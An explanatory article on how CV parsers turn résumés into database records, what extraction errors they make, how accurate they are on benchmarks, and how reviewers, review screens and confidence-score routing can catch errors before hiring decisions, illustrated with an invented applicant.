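# Human oversight of automated CV parsing: checking, correcting and signing off extracted data before hiring decisions

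## How a CV becomes a database record, and where people check it

A CV parser is software that automatically converts a job applicant's CV (résumé in American usage) into database fields with labels such as employer, job title, start date and degree. The fields for one applicant make up the parsed record. Employers keep these records in an applicant tracking system, a database in which recruiters store, search and filter applications and move them through the stages of hiring. Parsing saves a lot of retyping and lets recruiters compare thousands of CVs with different layouts. But searches and filters often use the parsed record, so a mistake in it can lose an applicant a job that her CV shows she is qualified for.

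Nora Lind, an invented applicant, has a CV with a narrow left column for dates and contact details and a wide right column for employers, job titles and descriptions. It lists two jobs of three years each, one from January 2016 to December 2018 and one from January 2021 to December 2023, for a total of six years. The parser loses the dates of the second job, so her record shows only three years of experience. The vacancy requires five, and the employer's filter, working as intended, removes her because of the parser's error.

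Human oversight of parsing means at least that someone can notice this and correct it. Who can do so depends on how the record is created.

### From file to fields

The process starts when an applicant uploads a CV to a careers site or a recruiter imports one. According to Zoho's *Parser Mapping*, a help page for the company's applicant tracking system, recruiters can import a compressed folder containing any number of CVs, up to a size limit. Lever's *Understanding Resume Parsing* warns that Lever's system cannot parse image files, and suggests testing a file by trying to highlight its text with the cursor. If that fails, the file is probably an image of a CV, such as a scan, and contains no text for the software to copy.

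Other systems handle images with optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the letters in them. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser in use at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The system converts every file to PDF and copies out any text the PDF contains, along with its position on the page. It then makes an image of the page, masks the areas whose text it has already copied, and runs OCR on the rest. Finally, it combines the two sets of text, which at this stage are complete but not yet in reading order.

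Sorting the pieces of text from top to bottom and left to right works for a single column, but on a two-column page it mixes one column's lines with the other's. About a fifth of the CVs that Zhu and colleagues examined had layouts of this kind. They trained an image-recognition model on around 500 CVs to draw boxes around the regions a person would read straight down. The software sorts the boxes, then the lines inside each box, and numbers every line.

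Lind's CV shows why even a good remedy may not be enough. If the software reads across the page, it puts her dates with the right jobs only where the lines happen to sit at the same height. If it correctly reads one column and then the other, all the dates come out before any of the jobs. A person can match them by looking across the page, but the parser has to work out which dates belong to which job from a stream of text. Here it attaches the first pair of dates to the 2016 job and leaves the second pair without a job.

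Once the text is in order, the parser labels it. Textkernel's *Parser Output*, the technical documentation for a widely sold parser, describes a common arrangement in which the software splits the CV into sections such as work history and education, then passes each section to a component built for that kind of information.

Parsers differ most in how they label text. Rule-based parsers use patterns hand-written by programmers, such as treating "Work Experience" as the start of a section and 01/2016 as a date. Machine-learning parsers infer such patterns from CVs that people have already labelled. Both kinds are fast, but Zhu and colleagues argue that these older systems cope poorly with the variety of real CVs. The newest kind gives the text to a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text generator, with an instruction to return the employers, job titles and dates. LLMs handle unusual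 wording better, but they are slower and cost more to run, and because they generate text, they can return something that was never in the CV. Textkernel's *LLM Parser* warns customers of plausible but false output. It also explains that the service switches to the standard parser when the LLM returns an error or takes more than a minute, so different software may process two applicants for the same vacancy.

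Developers can limit what the model invents. In the Alibaba system, the model gives line numbers for long job descriptions instead of writing them out, and ordinary software copies those lines from the source. The system then discards any entry whose identifying details, such as the company name and job title, do not appear in the original text. This will catch an employer the model invented, but it does not help Lind, because a missing date gives the software nothing to look up.

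### Normalisation and arithmetic

The parser next rewrites the values in standard forms, a step known as normalisation. Databases need this because a computer cannot compare "2020 – Now" and "2020 to Present" as written, although they mean the same thing. The step also adds detail that the applicant did not supply. In examples from RChilli, another parser vendor, a job that the CV dates "2020 – 2021" gets a start date of 1 January 2020. The parser also standardises job titles and skills. According to Textkernel's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software assigns each title to one of more than 4,500 professions and links it to O*NET and ISCO, the American and international classifications of occupations. On the same page, Textkernel asks customers to supply the date on which each CV was last modified. Without it, the software treats the latest job on an old CV as one the applicant still holds.

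The parser calculates total experience from the normalised dates, but the method varies by vendor. According to Textkernel's *Class ExperienceSummary*, a reference page for programmers, the company's software adds up the months between start and end dates, counts overlapping jobs once, and ignores applicants' own statements, such as "I have 15 years of experience". RChilli's parser compares the applicant's stated figure with the calculated one and keeps the higher, according to the company's *How do you calculate the total number of years in experience*.

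The difference could decide whether Lind passes the filter, which requires 60 months of experience. Her correct total is 36 + 36 = 72 months. Without the second job's dates, Textkernel's method gives 36 months and she fails. If the top of her CV mentions "six years' experience", RChilli's method gives six years and she passes, although the dates in her record are still wrong. RChilli's method would also let through an applicant who overstated the figure.

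### From fields to a decision

The record then goes into the applicant tracking system, and information can still be lost or misplaced in the transfer. An administrator decides which parser field fills which database field, and Zoho notes that changing this mapping does not update existing records. Some job boards ask applicants for their current location, and Lever says it copies that answer into the profile in place of the location from the CV. The profile can therefore show a blank or a dash even when the parser found the right location.

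Recruiters can search the stored fields using criteria they set themselves, or use what Textkernel calls matching, where the software works out the criteria from the job description and returns the candidates it scores highest. They can also use knock-out filters, which automatically remove applicants when a field fails a condition. RChilli's *Extracted Experience Sections* lists filtering by required experience as one use of its calculated experience total. *How is a candidate's years of experience calculated?*, from the hiring platform Get on Board, recommends the same use for an AI estimate. The platform describes this estimate as "not a verified data point", and gaps or unusual formatting can make it inaccurate.

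A search can exclude Lind as effectively as a knock-out filter does. ZenATS's *AI-Based CV Parser* describes a filter that lets the recruiter set a range of years. If the recruiter asks for five or more, Lind does not appear in the results, although she is still in the database with no recorded rejection.

Some automatic rejections do not depend on parsing. The rules in Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications*, a guide to another applicant tracking system, use the answers that applicants give on the application form, and they run only when the applicant submits it. In its *Key findings*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found employers using yes-or-no "kill questions" about the right to work and required qualifications. If the employer had asked Lind directly whether she had five years' experience, she would have answered yes, and the lost dates would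 have done no harm at that step. This protection is weaker if the parser filled in the form for her, because an answer she did not correct may be the parser's.

Employers may then score and rank applicants before anyone decides whom to interview. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO found some employers doing this from CVs and written applications, before any direct human contact. The evidence comes from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, a group too small and self-selected to show how common the practice is.

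### Where a person can step in

The applicant can check the extracted data first, at upload. CSU Pueblo's *Applying for a Position in Workday*, a university's guide for job applicants, tells them to fill in the form automatically from their CV and then review all entries before submitting. Lind can do this better than anyone because she knows when she worked where, but she can correct only what she can see. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a page from the administrator guide to the same software, explains that employers can hide parsing from outside applicants and keep it available to recruiters. If a recruiter parses her CV later, she has no part in it. A form that shows her the dates also may not show her the total that the software will calculate from them.

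A recruiter can check the record at intake. Zoho's import process includes a screen where the recruiter reviews and edits the extracted details, then clicks to update. The recruiter does not know Lind's history but can find the missing dates in her CV. This check is hard to do at high volume. The Alibaba system processes 240 to 300 CVs a minute, far faster than anyone could compare them with their records.

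Warnings from the software could narrow the search for errors, and Textkernel's parser produces codes for a CV in columns and for a job without a start or end date. But Textkernel treats these codes as comments on the quality of the CV and insists that customers should never read them as a sign that parsing failed. In Lind's case, it would be a mistake to attribute the code to the quality of her CV. The code for a missing date is the same whether she left the date out or the parser lost it, so someone has to look at the CV to find out which happened.

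Later, a recruiter can check the record again before rejecting or shortlisting someone. Recruiters tend to open the applications of people they are about to interview, so they have a fair chance of catching errors in an applicant's favour. They are less likely to catch errors that count against an applicant, because a knock-out filter may act before anybody has looked. Some systems let a recruiter intervene after an automatic rejection, but only if someone checks the rejected applications. Ashby lets employers delay the rejection email by a set number of business days, during which a recruiter can cancel it, and offers a filter that lists everyone the rules have rejected. Rise's *Set up Applicant Auto-Rejection* describes a similar system that records the reason for each rejection and lets a recruiter move the applicant back to the start.

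The last chance to check the record comes when an applicant complains and a reviewer reopens the case. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO had standard procedures for contesting a decision. The reviewer has time and a reason to be suspicious, which the recruiter at intake usually lacks. But this check happens only if the applicant complains. If Lind's rejection email does not mention three years of experience, she has no particular reason to think that her dates went missing.

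### The record check and the decision review

People at these four points may be doing either of two different jobs. In the record check, a person compares the parsed record with the CV to find extraction errors, which are fields that are missing, wrong, misplaced or invented. The CV usually shows what the field should contain. The check does not establish whether the CV is true, so if Lind had made up her second job, a perfect record would still include it.

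In the decision review, a person assesses for themselves whether the applicant should progress, and has the authority to depart from the system's output. This calls for judgement about the work and the person, and two competent reviewers may disagree. The review is also limited by the information the reviewer looks at. A recruiter who works only from the parsed profile will assess Lind as someone with three years' experience, however carefully they think.

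Suppose a recruiter at intake spots the gap and types in January 2021 to December 2023. The record now matches the CV, the total rises to six years, and Lind passes the filter. A ranking tool then places her 140th out of 200, and the recruiter rejects everyone below 50th without opening their applications. The record check succeeded, but the decision review failed because no person assessed her.

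Suppose that nobody corrects the record, but a recruiter opens Lind's CV before the rejection goes out. The recruiter reads about both jobs, decides that her experience suits the post, and overrides the filter to invite her to interview. This is a real decision review with a good result for Lind, but the dates are still missing from the database. Six months later, a colleague with another vacancy searches it for people with at least five years' experience, and Lind is not in the results.

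## What counts as an extraction error, and how common errors are

Lind's missing dates are an omission, which means the CV contains a value that the record lacks. Parsers make at least four other kinds of error, which differ in the harm they do and how easily a person can spot them.

### Five kinds of error

An omission is easy to overlook because the empty field looks the same as it would if the applicant had given no information. A wrong value is one that differs from the CV. If OCR misreads the start of Lind's first job as January 2018 instead of January 2016, a three-year job appears to have lasted one year.

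A parser can also attach a correct value to the wrong job, for instance by giving Lind's first employer the dates of her second. This error is harder to catch, since anyone who searches the CV for those dates will find them. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from business documents, describes such mismatches as one of the typical failures on long lists. *Beyond Human Labels* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure on a CV with several roles, where smaller language models merged the bullet points of different roles and dropped one role's description.

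An invented value appears in the record but nowhere in the CV. Zhang and colleagues found that the characteristic mistake on dense forms is filling in a field that is blank on the page. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated test with the same name, counts inventions separately from omissions because an omission loses true information, while an invention adds false information. If the parser gave Lind a certificate she never earned, she might pass a filter she should fail, and then look dishonest at the interview.

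In faulty normalisation, the parser copies the text correctly but puts it in the wrong category. *JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 355,000 CVs from the Flemish public employment service were turned into a research dataset. One rule converts "Hogeschool", a type of college, into a bachelor's degree, which would be wrong for someone who took a shorter course there. Another puts degrees outside the researchers' list into a category called "None", together with primary education. Such errors add some noise to a research dataset, but if a recruiter were filtering for graduates, the second rule could remove an applicant whose foreign degree has an unfamiliar name.

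Two other problems can look like extraction errors. One is poor judgement about accurate data. If Lind's record correctly shows both jobs and a recruiter rejects her because of the two-year gap between them, that may be a poor decision, but changing the record won't fix it. The other is a false statement in the CV, which a good parser will copy as written. Only evidence from outside the CV, such as a reference, can expose it.

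### Precision and recall

Researchers usually measure extraction field by field, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the values the parser returns that are correct. Recall is the share of the values in the CV that the parser returns correctly. If a CV contains 20 values and the parser returns 18, of which 17 are correct, precision is 17/18, or 94%, and recall is 17/20, or 85%. An omission lowers only recall, an invention lowers only precision, and a wrong value lowers both.

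The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 89%. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, so a parser cannot get a high score by returning only a few easy values.

A single score can still hide missing data. When Zhu and colleagues tested Bello, a commercial parser, on 100 real CVs, its precision on dates was 97% and its recall 81%. Nearly all the dates it extracted were correct, but almost one in five of the dates in the CVs was missing from its records or wrong, and most of those were missing. A recruiter who checked only the dates in Bello's records might therefore have concluded that the parser was reliable.

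*JobMatchAI* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a job-matching platform, whose parser reached 94% precision but 12% recall for skills on 45 labelled CVs. At that recall, the record of an applicant who lists 25 skills would contain three of them, and she would not appear in searches for any of the other 22.

### What the benchmarks found

Ling and colleagues built ResumeBench, a benchmark of 2,500 synthetic CVs with known correct answers, using 50 templates in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish. They tested 24 language models, most of them from 2024 and all well behind today's best. One of the strongest, Qwen-2.5-72B, returned machine-readable output for 99.7% of the CVs, but on average only 62% of the expected section and field labels appeared in the right place. The other measures compare the overall structure and wording of the record with the correct answer. None of them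 counts wrong dates or employers, so ResumeBench is better for ranking models than for estimating how many errors a recruiter will meet.

Synthetic CVs may also be too easy. In a smaller experiment with a shorter list of fields, Ling and colleagues compared synthetic CVs with real ones from the internet. On a measure of how closely the extracted wording matched the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.93 on the synthetic CVs and 0.77 on the real ones.

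Zhu and colleagues came closer to a usable error rate in October 2025. On their 100 real CVs, the Alibaba system with the language model Claude 4 reached a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, compared with 84% and 75% for Bello. (The paper also reports an overall F1 of 96% for the Alibaba system, but an F1 averaged over the same fields cannot be higher than both precision and recall.) The results varied a lot by type of field, with the system's F1 at 97% for dates and 85% for long job descriptions. Claude 4 alone, without the software that puts columns in order, scored 99% for dates and 55% for descriptions.

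These figures probably make the system look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. First, the scoring accepts partial matches for employers and job titles, so "Manager" could pass for "Assistant Manager". Second, the researchers made the answer key by running the CVs through their own pipeline with another model and having people correct the results, so any mistake those people missed would count in the system's favour.

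Newer models have scored much lower on CVs, mainly because of strict marking. In February 2026, Ferguson and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to fill in 31 fields from each of seven CVs. Overall, 18% of the fields passed, and the best model, Opus 4.5, scored 24%. But 16 of the 42 replies were in an invalid format, and all 31 fields in each were marked as failures. The marking can also fail a whole list because its structure differs from the answer key. Ferguson and colleagues blame this for low scores on sports results, where most individual values were right.

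Invalid replies are less dangerous than a plausible record with a missing job, because software can detect an invalid reply and try again. In the JobHop project, about 50,500 of some 400,000 CVs failed on the first attempt, and a second pass recovered all of them.

The best models in late 2026 are stronger still, but the latest extraction tests do not use CVs. In July, Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy of 88% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on business documents of up to ten pages, and 97% for LlamaExtract, a specialised product sold by their employer. In November, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, tested newer systems on 100 documents they had designed to be difficult, with charts, diagrams and unusual terminology. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of them without error and GPT-6 Astra 59. CVs are shorter and simpler, so these models would probably do better on them, but neither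 test shows by how much.

An employer's parser may not use such a model. Opus 5.5 cost about 41 cents a page in the November test, so parsing 1,000 three-page CVs would cost more than $1,200. Alibaba chose a small, fast model for its system, and Textkernel's LLM service sometimes falls back on an older parser.

### Whether there is one correct record

All these scores depend on an answer key, and people do not always agree on what it should contain. Johary and colleagues measured the disagreement on 200 CVs with three sets of labels. People wrote the first set over about 60 hours. The AI model Claude Sonnet made the second by revising the first for consistency, and wrote the third without seeing the others. On a 100-point scale, the human labels scored 86.6 for agreement with the other two sets. The best parser in the study, based on the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B, scored 83.9 against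 the human labels. Against the third set, the parser scored 88.0, and the agreement between label sets was 89.1.

Johary and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining error comes from real ambiguity in the CVs. This is plausible, but similar totals can include different kinds of error. The annotators might disagree about where a job description ends, while the parser misses a date that every annotator can see. The researchers also acknowledge that labels written by one language model may share the biases of another, which would make the parser look more accurate than it is.

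The score of 83.9 includes partial credit, so it does not mean that 84% of the fields were right. A date gets 85 points if the year and month are correct, 60 if only the year is correct, and 15 if it does not match at all. A score like this is useful for comparing parsers, but it does not show how many applicants have a wrong date in their record.

Dates come closest to having a clear right answer. If Lind's CV says January 2021, any other month is an error. But if it said only "2021", the right answer would depend on the rule being used. Johary and colleagues tell their model not to invent a month, while RChilli's parser fills in 1 January. The number of jobs can also depend on a rule. The JobHop software combines consecutive entries for the same role at the same employer, while another parser may list them separately. A reviewer has to know which rule applies before calling such a field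 wrong.

What counts as an error is much less clear for skills. Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Perspective to AI-based Candidate Screening*, had 41 graduate students of hospitality management mark the skills in 46 CVs from their own group. The students' combined marks covered about 24 different skills per CV. A conversational language model extracted about 50 per CV from the same set, a model trained on labelled examples 36, and a rule-based system 13.

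Some of the differences are plain errors, such as the rule-based system's "hotel led" and "management graduated". Others are matters of opinion, such as the language model's "managing large groups", which one recruiter might call a skill and another a description of a job. The researchers point out that recruiters normally read a CV with a particular vacancy in mind, and the students had none. A reviewer can confirm that a skill in the record appears in the CV, but there may be no definite answer to whether the list is complete.

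### From wrong fields to wrong records

A recruiter deals with whole records, and a small error rate per field adds up. Consider a record with five jobs, the median in the JobHop dataset, and four fields for each: employer, title, start date and end date. That makes 20 fields. If each is right 98% of the time and errors are independent of each other, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance of at least one error is

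1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

or about one record in three. To bring this down to one in twenty, the parser would have to get each field right 99.7% of the time.

Longer records are more likely to contain an error. Ferguson and colleagues' annotators found 1,007 values in their seven CVs, or about 144 in each. At 98% accuracy per value, about 95% of records that long would contain at least one error, though many of these errors would be too small to affect a decision.

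Assuming that errors are independent is unrealistic, because one mistake often causes several. A parser that misreads the columns in Lind's CV may lose every date on the page. With 20 fields per record and 98% accuracy per field, the share of records containing an error can be anywhere from 2% to 40%. It is 2% if the errors all fall in the same records, which are then wrong in every field, and 40% if no record has more than one error (20 × 2%).

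Suppose, more realistically, that a fifth of applicants have CVs with columns, roughly the share that Zhu and colleagues found. The parser gets 92% of fields right on these CVs and 99.5% on the rest, which still averages 98%. If errors are independent within each group, about 24% of all records contain an error, fewer than before, but this includes 81% of records from CVs with columns and 10% of the rest. An employer who knew only the average accuracy could not tell that errors were concentrated in CVs with columns.

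An extraction tool can get most fields right and still make an error in most documents. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) tested several models on insurance claims, where each output contains groups of related fields. Claude Opus 4.7 got every field right in 83% of the groups, but only 43% of its complete outputs were correct. A vendor that advertises accuracy per field is therefore giving employers a higher figure than the share of CVs its tool extracts without error.

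### Whose records contain more errors

The best evidence of unequal error rates concerns layout. Of the 50 templates in ResumeBench, the worst scored about 12% below average. It had a single column with many sections and several levels of detail inside each job. Another template scored 11% below average. It had two columns, split about 3 to 7, with personal details on the left and experience on the right, much like Lind's CV.

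It is less clear that layout often causes missing dates. When Zhu and colleagues switched off the step that puts columns in order, accuracy on synthetic CVs fell from 86% to 76% for long descriptions, but only from 89.7% to 89.2% for dates. This measure leaves out jobs that the parser missed completely, so it may understate the effect. Still, the result suggests that columns more often cause garbled job descriptions than missing dates like Lind's.

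Language made a large difference for some of the models in ResumeBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned readable output for 90% of English CVs and 74% of Spanish ones. The best models exceeded 99% in all five languages when the researchers required a fixed output format. But readable output can still contain wrong values. All five languages are also widely used in business, so the results are weak evidence about CVs in a language such as Amharic. Ling and colleagues also found that smaller models left more records incomplete in business and social science than in science and engineering.

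There is very little evidence about how accurately parsers extract names. The parser in *JobMatchAI* had an F1 of only 0.64 for names, which is low for something that almost every CV contains, but this average cannot show whether some kinds of name are extracted less accurately than others. Neutral fields such as degree and company can also go missing more often for one group of applicants, although Ling and colleagues argue that extracting such fields makes parsing less open to bias than hiring algorithms. A direct test would change only the name on a CV and compare the extracted records. The JobHop data could not support this test because the employment service had masked personal details before sharing the CVs.

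Evidence about unusual careers is also thin, but the JobHop rules show how a problem could arise. The researchers tell their model to split grouped entries, such as a list of temporary jobs, into separate ones. They later delete any CV with more than 20 jobs because they assume the file is probably not a CV. If an agency worker listed 21 short assignments under one heading, their CV would be removed from the dataset even if the parser had read every line correctly.

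## Comparing extracted fields with the source document

Reviewers usually check a record on a screen that shows the original CV beside the parsed fields. They compare each value with the CV and correct the field if the two differ. On a basic screen they have to find each value in the CV themselves, but a more helpful one links each field to its source, so that clicking on a job title highlights those words on the page.

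### What the screen can show

Links from extracted fields to the source document work only if the parser records where each value came from. LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software, advertises page references and positions for every element it extracts from a CV. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) describes output in which each field also has a confidence score and a decision to accept it or send it to a person.

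Some tools also show how closely each extracted value matches the source text. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes one for scientific papers that, on request, also finds the three most relevant paragraphs and puts the matching words in bold. With CVs, a weak match could reveal a certificate that the applicant never listed. It could also be a false alarm, for example when the parser has normalised a job title so that it no longer matches the applicant's wording.

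Because a field can be blank for several reasons, empty fields need labels that distinguish those the parser does not try to fill from those for which it found no data. Workday's parser, according to the company's guide, does not fill in languages, skills or any field the employer has hidden, so a blank under "Languages" does not mean that the applicant speaks only one.

A screen can also show the text the parser did not use. The software greys out every word it has put into a field, so any text still in black is either irrelevant, like a page number, or missing from the record.

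*Resume document parsing using computer vision and optical character recognition* (US 11962708), a US patent granted in April 2024, describes an interface for labelling text directly on the CV page. A job seeker uploads a CV, and the software draws a box around each block of text it detects. It then goes through a list of labels, and for each one the user drags a rectangle around all the blocks that belong to it. The software merges their text into one group, even if the blocks were on different lines. Users can also add their own labels. The system can store the original boxes and the corrected groups as training data.

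This would suit Lind well because her second pair of dates would have its own box, and she could drag one rectangle around it and the job beside it. But the patented process finishes when the user has dealt with every label, even if some blocks are still unlabelled. A reviewer working quickly could therefore miss a block.

### From the fields to the page, and back

Lind's record contains both her jobs, but only the first has dates. A reviewer who starts from the fields and checks them against the page clicks on the 2016 dates, sees them highlighted in the left column and moves on. The date fields for the second job are empty, so there is nothing to click. The reviewer may wonder why, or may assume that Lind left the dates out. If the parser had lost the whole job, the reviewer would not see even an empty field.

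A reviewer who works from the CV to the extracted fields reads "January 2021" in the left column and finds it missing from the record. This direction catches omissions, the errors most likely to make an applicant fail a filter. It is poor at catching inventions, such as a certificate that is not in the CV, because nothing in the CV prompts the reviewer to look for them. A complete check therefore also has to go from the fields to the CV, which takes longer.

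The view of unused text shortens the second pass. On Lind's CV, it would leave a few headings and the dates of her second job in black. It would not help if the parser had attached those dates to her first job, because the software would count them as used. Clicking on the wrong dates would seem to confirm them, since the highlighted words would match the field exactly. The screen should highlight a job's employer, title and dates together, so that the reviewer could see that the dates are beside a different employer.

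### Whether links and highlights help

Experiments on other kinds of document suggest that help finding the source makes checking faster but can also make people less critical. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 American adults online to check a language model's answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers gave one group the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

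| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who read the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. An employer that measured only overall accuracy could miss this, because the three groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

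The results are encouraging for screens that show a passage from the CV, but they give reason to avoid adding a model's argument for its own answer. The kind of help made no detectable difference to accuracy on short factual answers, such as where a study took place, and most CV fields are short and factual. The experiment also provides little evidence about omissions, because the researchers chose only questions that every article answered. They cite earlier evidence that people work faster with excerpts than with the full text but miss more information.

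Highlighting has a similar drawback. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. Students who saw answers in which the model had highlighted the facts it used took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for students who saw no highlights. They recognised slightly more of the correct answers (84% against 79%) but spotted fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%). Individual results varied widely. The students probably treated the highlights as evidence, although the same model produced both the highlights and the mistakes.

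Highlights may still be necessary when the source passage is long. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) studied eight people checking answers about legal, financial and other documents. It found that long passages were hard to interpret, and one participant said that highlighting sentences within them helped a lot.

Links to the source CV help only if reviewers open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people may treat the presence of a source as a sign of credibility, and cites an experiment in which participants rarely clicked on one. Showing the relevant part of the CV automatically is safer than relying on reviewers to click.

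### Confidence scores and calibration

A reviewer cannot tell from a source link which fields are likely to be wrong. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) finds the same problem with citations in commercial chatbots. Many extraction systems include confidence scores meant to identify likely errors. In a process known as routing, the software accepts fields that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

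Scores are calibrated if they match how often the parser is right, so 90% of the fields with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Calibration alone does not make scores useful for routing. If a parser gets 98% of fields right and gives every field a score of 0.98, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but reviewers cannot use them to decide which fields to check. For routing, wrong fields must also score lower than correct ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

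The two obvious confidence scores from a language model are the probability it gave to the text it wrote and the confidence it states when asked. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested both on invoices using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that got about a quarter of the fields wrong. The AUC was 0.71 for the probability and 0.69 for the stated confidence. A classifier that combined 40 signals, including the legibility of the page and whether two differently worded requests gave the same value, reached 0.93, though on only 267 test fields. Stated confidence may be more reliable in newer models. On shop receipts, *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* reports an AUC of 0.85 for the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 5.

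*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence from a system in everyday use, one that government offices in Bangladesh use to digitise land registers. A model drafts each record, a member of staff checks it beside the scanned page, and a second person approves it. The model assigns a probability to each token (a short piece of text) it writes, and the lowest of these is the field's score. This score had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97. The probability of the first token alone was close to useless on one of the two tasks, because a misread digit is often not the first. A CV parser that reads 2016 as 2018 would have the same problem.

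If every field on a page scores at least 0.99 and no other warning appears, the reviewer gets a quick check, with the values in large type beside the scan and a single key to confirm them. Under the 0.99 rule, 2,702 test pages from the registers' indexes (53%) went to the quick check, and only 19 of them contained an error. But in five of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the quick-check pages were correct. Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for each new village, and an audit of the pages that pass.

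For CVs, the equivalent of a new village is an unfamiliar layout or language. A parser's scores are unlikely to work as well as those in Bangladesh, where the researchers trained the model on about 130,000 pages of two fixed types. Developers can set a threshold more rigorously, as *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) does for financial documents. It uses documents with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted fields within a chosen limit, with a stated level of statistical certainty. The limit applies to the average over similar documents, so the error rate could stay within it for an employer's applicants overall but exceed it for the one in five whose CVs have columns.

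The right threshold also depends on what the field is for. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, c the cost of reviewing it, L the loss if it is wrong, and r the chance that it is still wrong after review. Accepting the field without review has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it has an expected loss of c + rL. Review is better when

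q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose r is 1% and the loss from a wrong date is 100 times the cost of a review, because a knock-out filter uses the date. The threshold is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98. For a street address, where the loss from an error is only twice the cost of a review, the threshold is 0.49. Much of the loss from a wrong date falls on the applicant, so an employer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

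The probability should also refer to the value the decision depends on, which for Lind is total experience, calculated from four dates. If each date has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.98^4, or about 92%. A threshold of 98% would accept each date separately, even though the probability for the total is well below it.

### What routing leaves behind

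Suppose a parser returns 1,000 fields, of which 20 are wrong. The software flags 100 fields for review, including 70% of the errors, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they are shown. The number of errors left is

20 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 8.8

Of these, six were never flagged and 2.8, on average, got past a reviewer. Better reviewers could remove only the 2.8.

More errors remain if the parser is wrong but gives high confidence scores. Suppose most of the errors come from CVs with columns, where the parser attaches clearly printed dates to the wrong jobs. It has copied each date correctly, so the scores are high, and the software flags only 30% of the errors. The reviewers are as careful as before, but 20 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 15.2 errors remain. Kumar explains that a model's probabilities measure its confidence in the words it generates. If OCR has garbled the page, the model may copy the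 garbled text with high confidence.

Omissions may not be scored at all. If the parser in the first case also left out five values and doesn't score empty fields, 13.8 errors remain, including Lind's missing dates. An employer can avoid this by sending every record with an empty date field to a reviewer, whatever its other scores are.

Checking all 1,000 fields would show reviewers every error except omissions. If they still caught 80%, only four of the 20 errors would remain, but they would have to read ten times as many fields. They would also see errors less often, since 2% of all fields are wrong, compared with 14% of flagged fields. If this made reviewers less alert and their catch rate fell to 56%, the full check would leave 8.8 errors, the same number as routing did.

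### How well people spot errors

The 80% catch rate is only an assumption, and experiments on data entry give reason to doubt it. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), 38 students each checked 680 spreadsheet entries, some with planted errors, against paper forms. The task is close to a recruiter's check of a parsed record against a CV. Students who compared the two by eye left an average of 12.4 errors, while those who retyped the data, with the computer highlighting any mismatch, left an average of 0.5. A third group, of only seven students, checked the screen while someone read the forms aloud and left an average of 1.1. Only the difference between retyping and checking by eye was statistically significant.

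Barchard and Pace (2011, *Preventing human error*) randomly assigned 195 students to one of three ways of entering data from 30 forms. Checking entries by eye left about 30 times as many errors as entering everything twice, and was not significantly better than entering the data once without checking.

Checking by eye is sometimes more effective. Munim and colleagues timed four operators who typed some pages from scratch and checked the model's drafts of others. Checking was about three times as fast and at least as accurate, with every important field right on 59 of 60 checked index pages, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones. These findings are compatible with the student experiments, because the study compared checking a good draft with typing each page once from old handwriting, which is hard to type correctly. It did not test whether a second, independent entry would have caught more errors.

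People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, misses became much more common as targets became rare, and later work found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

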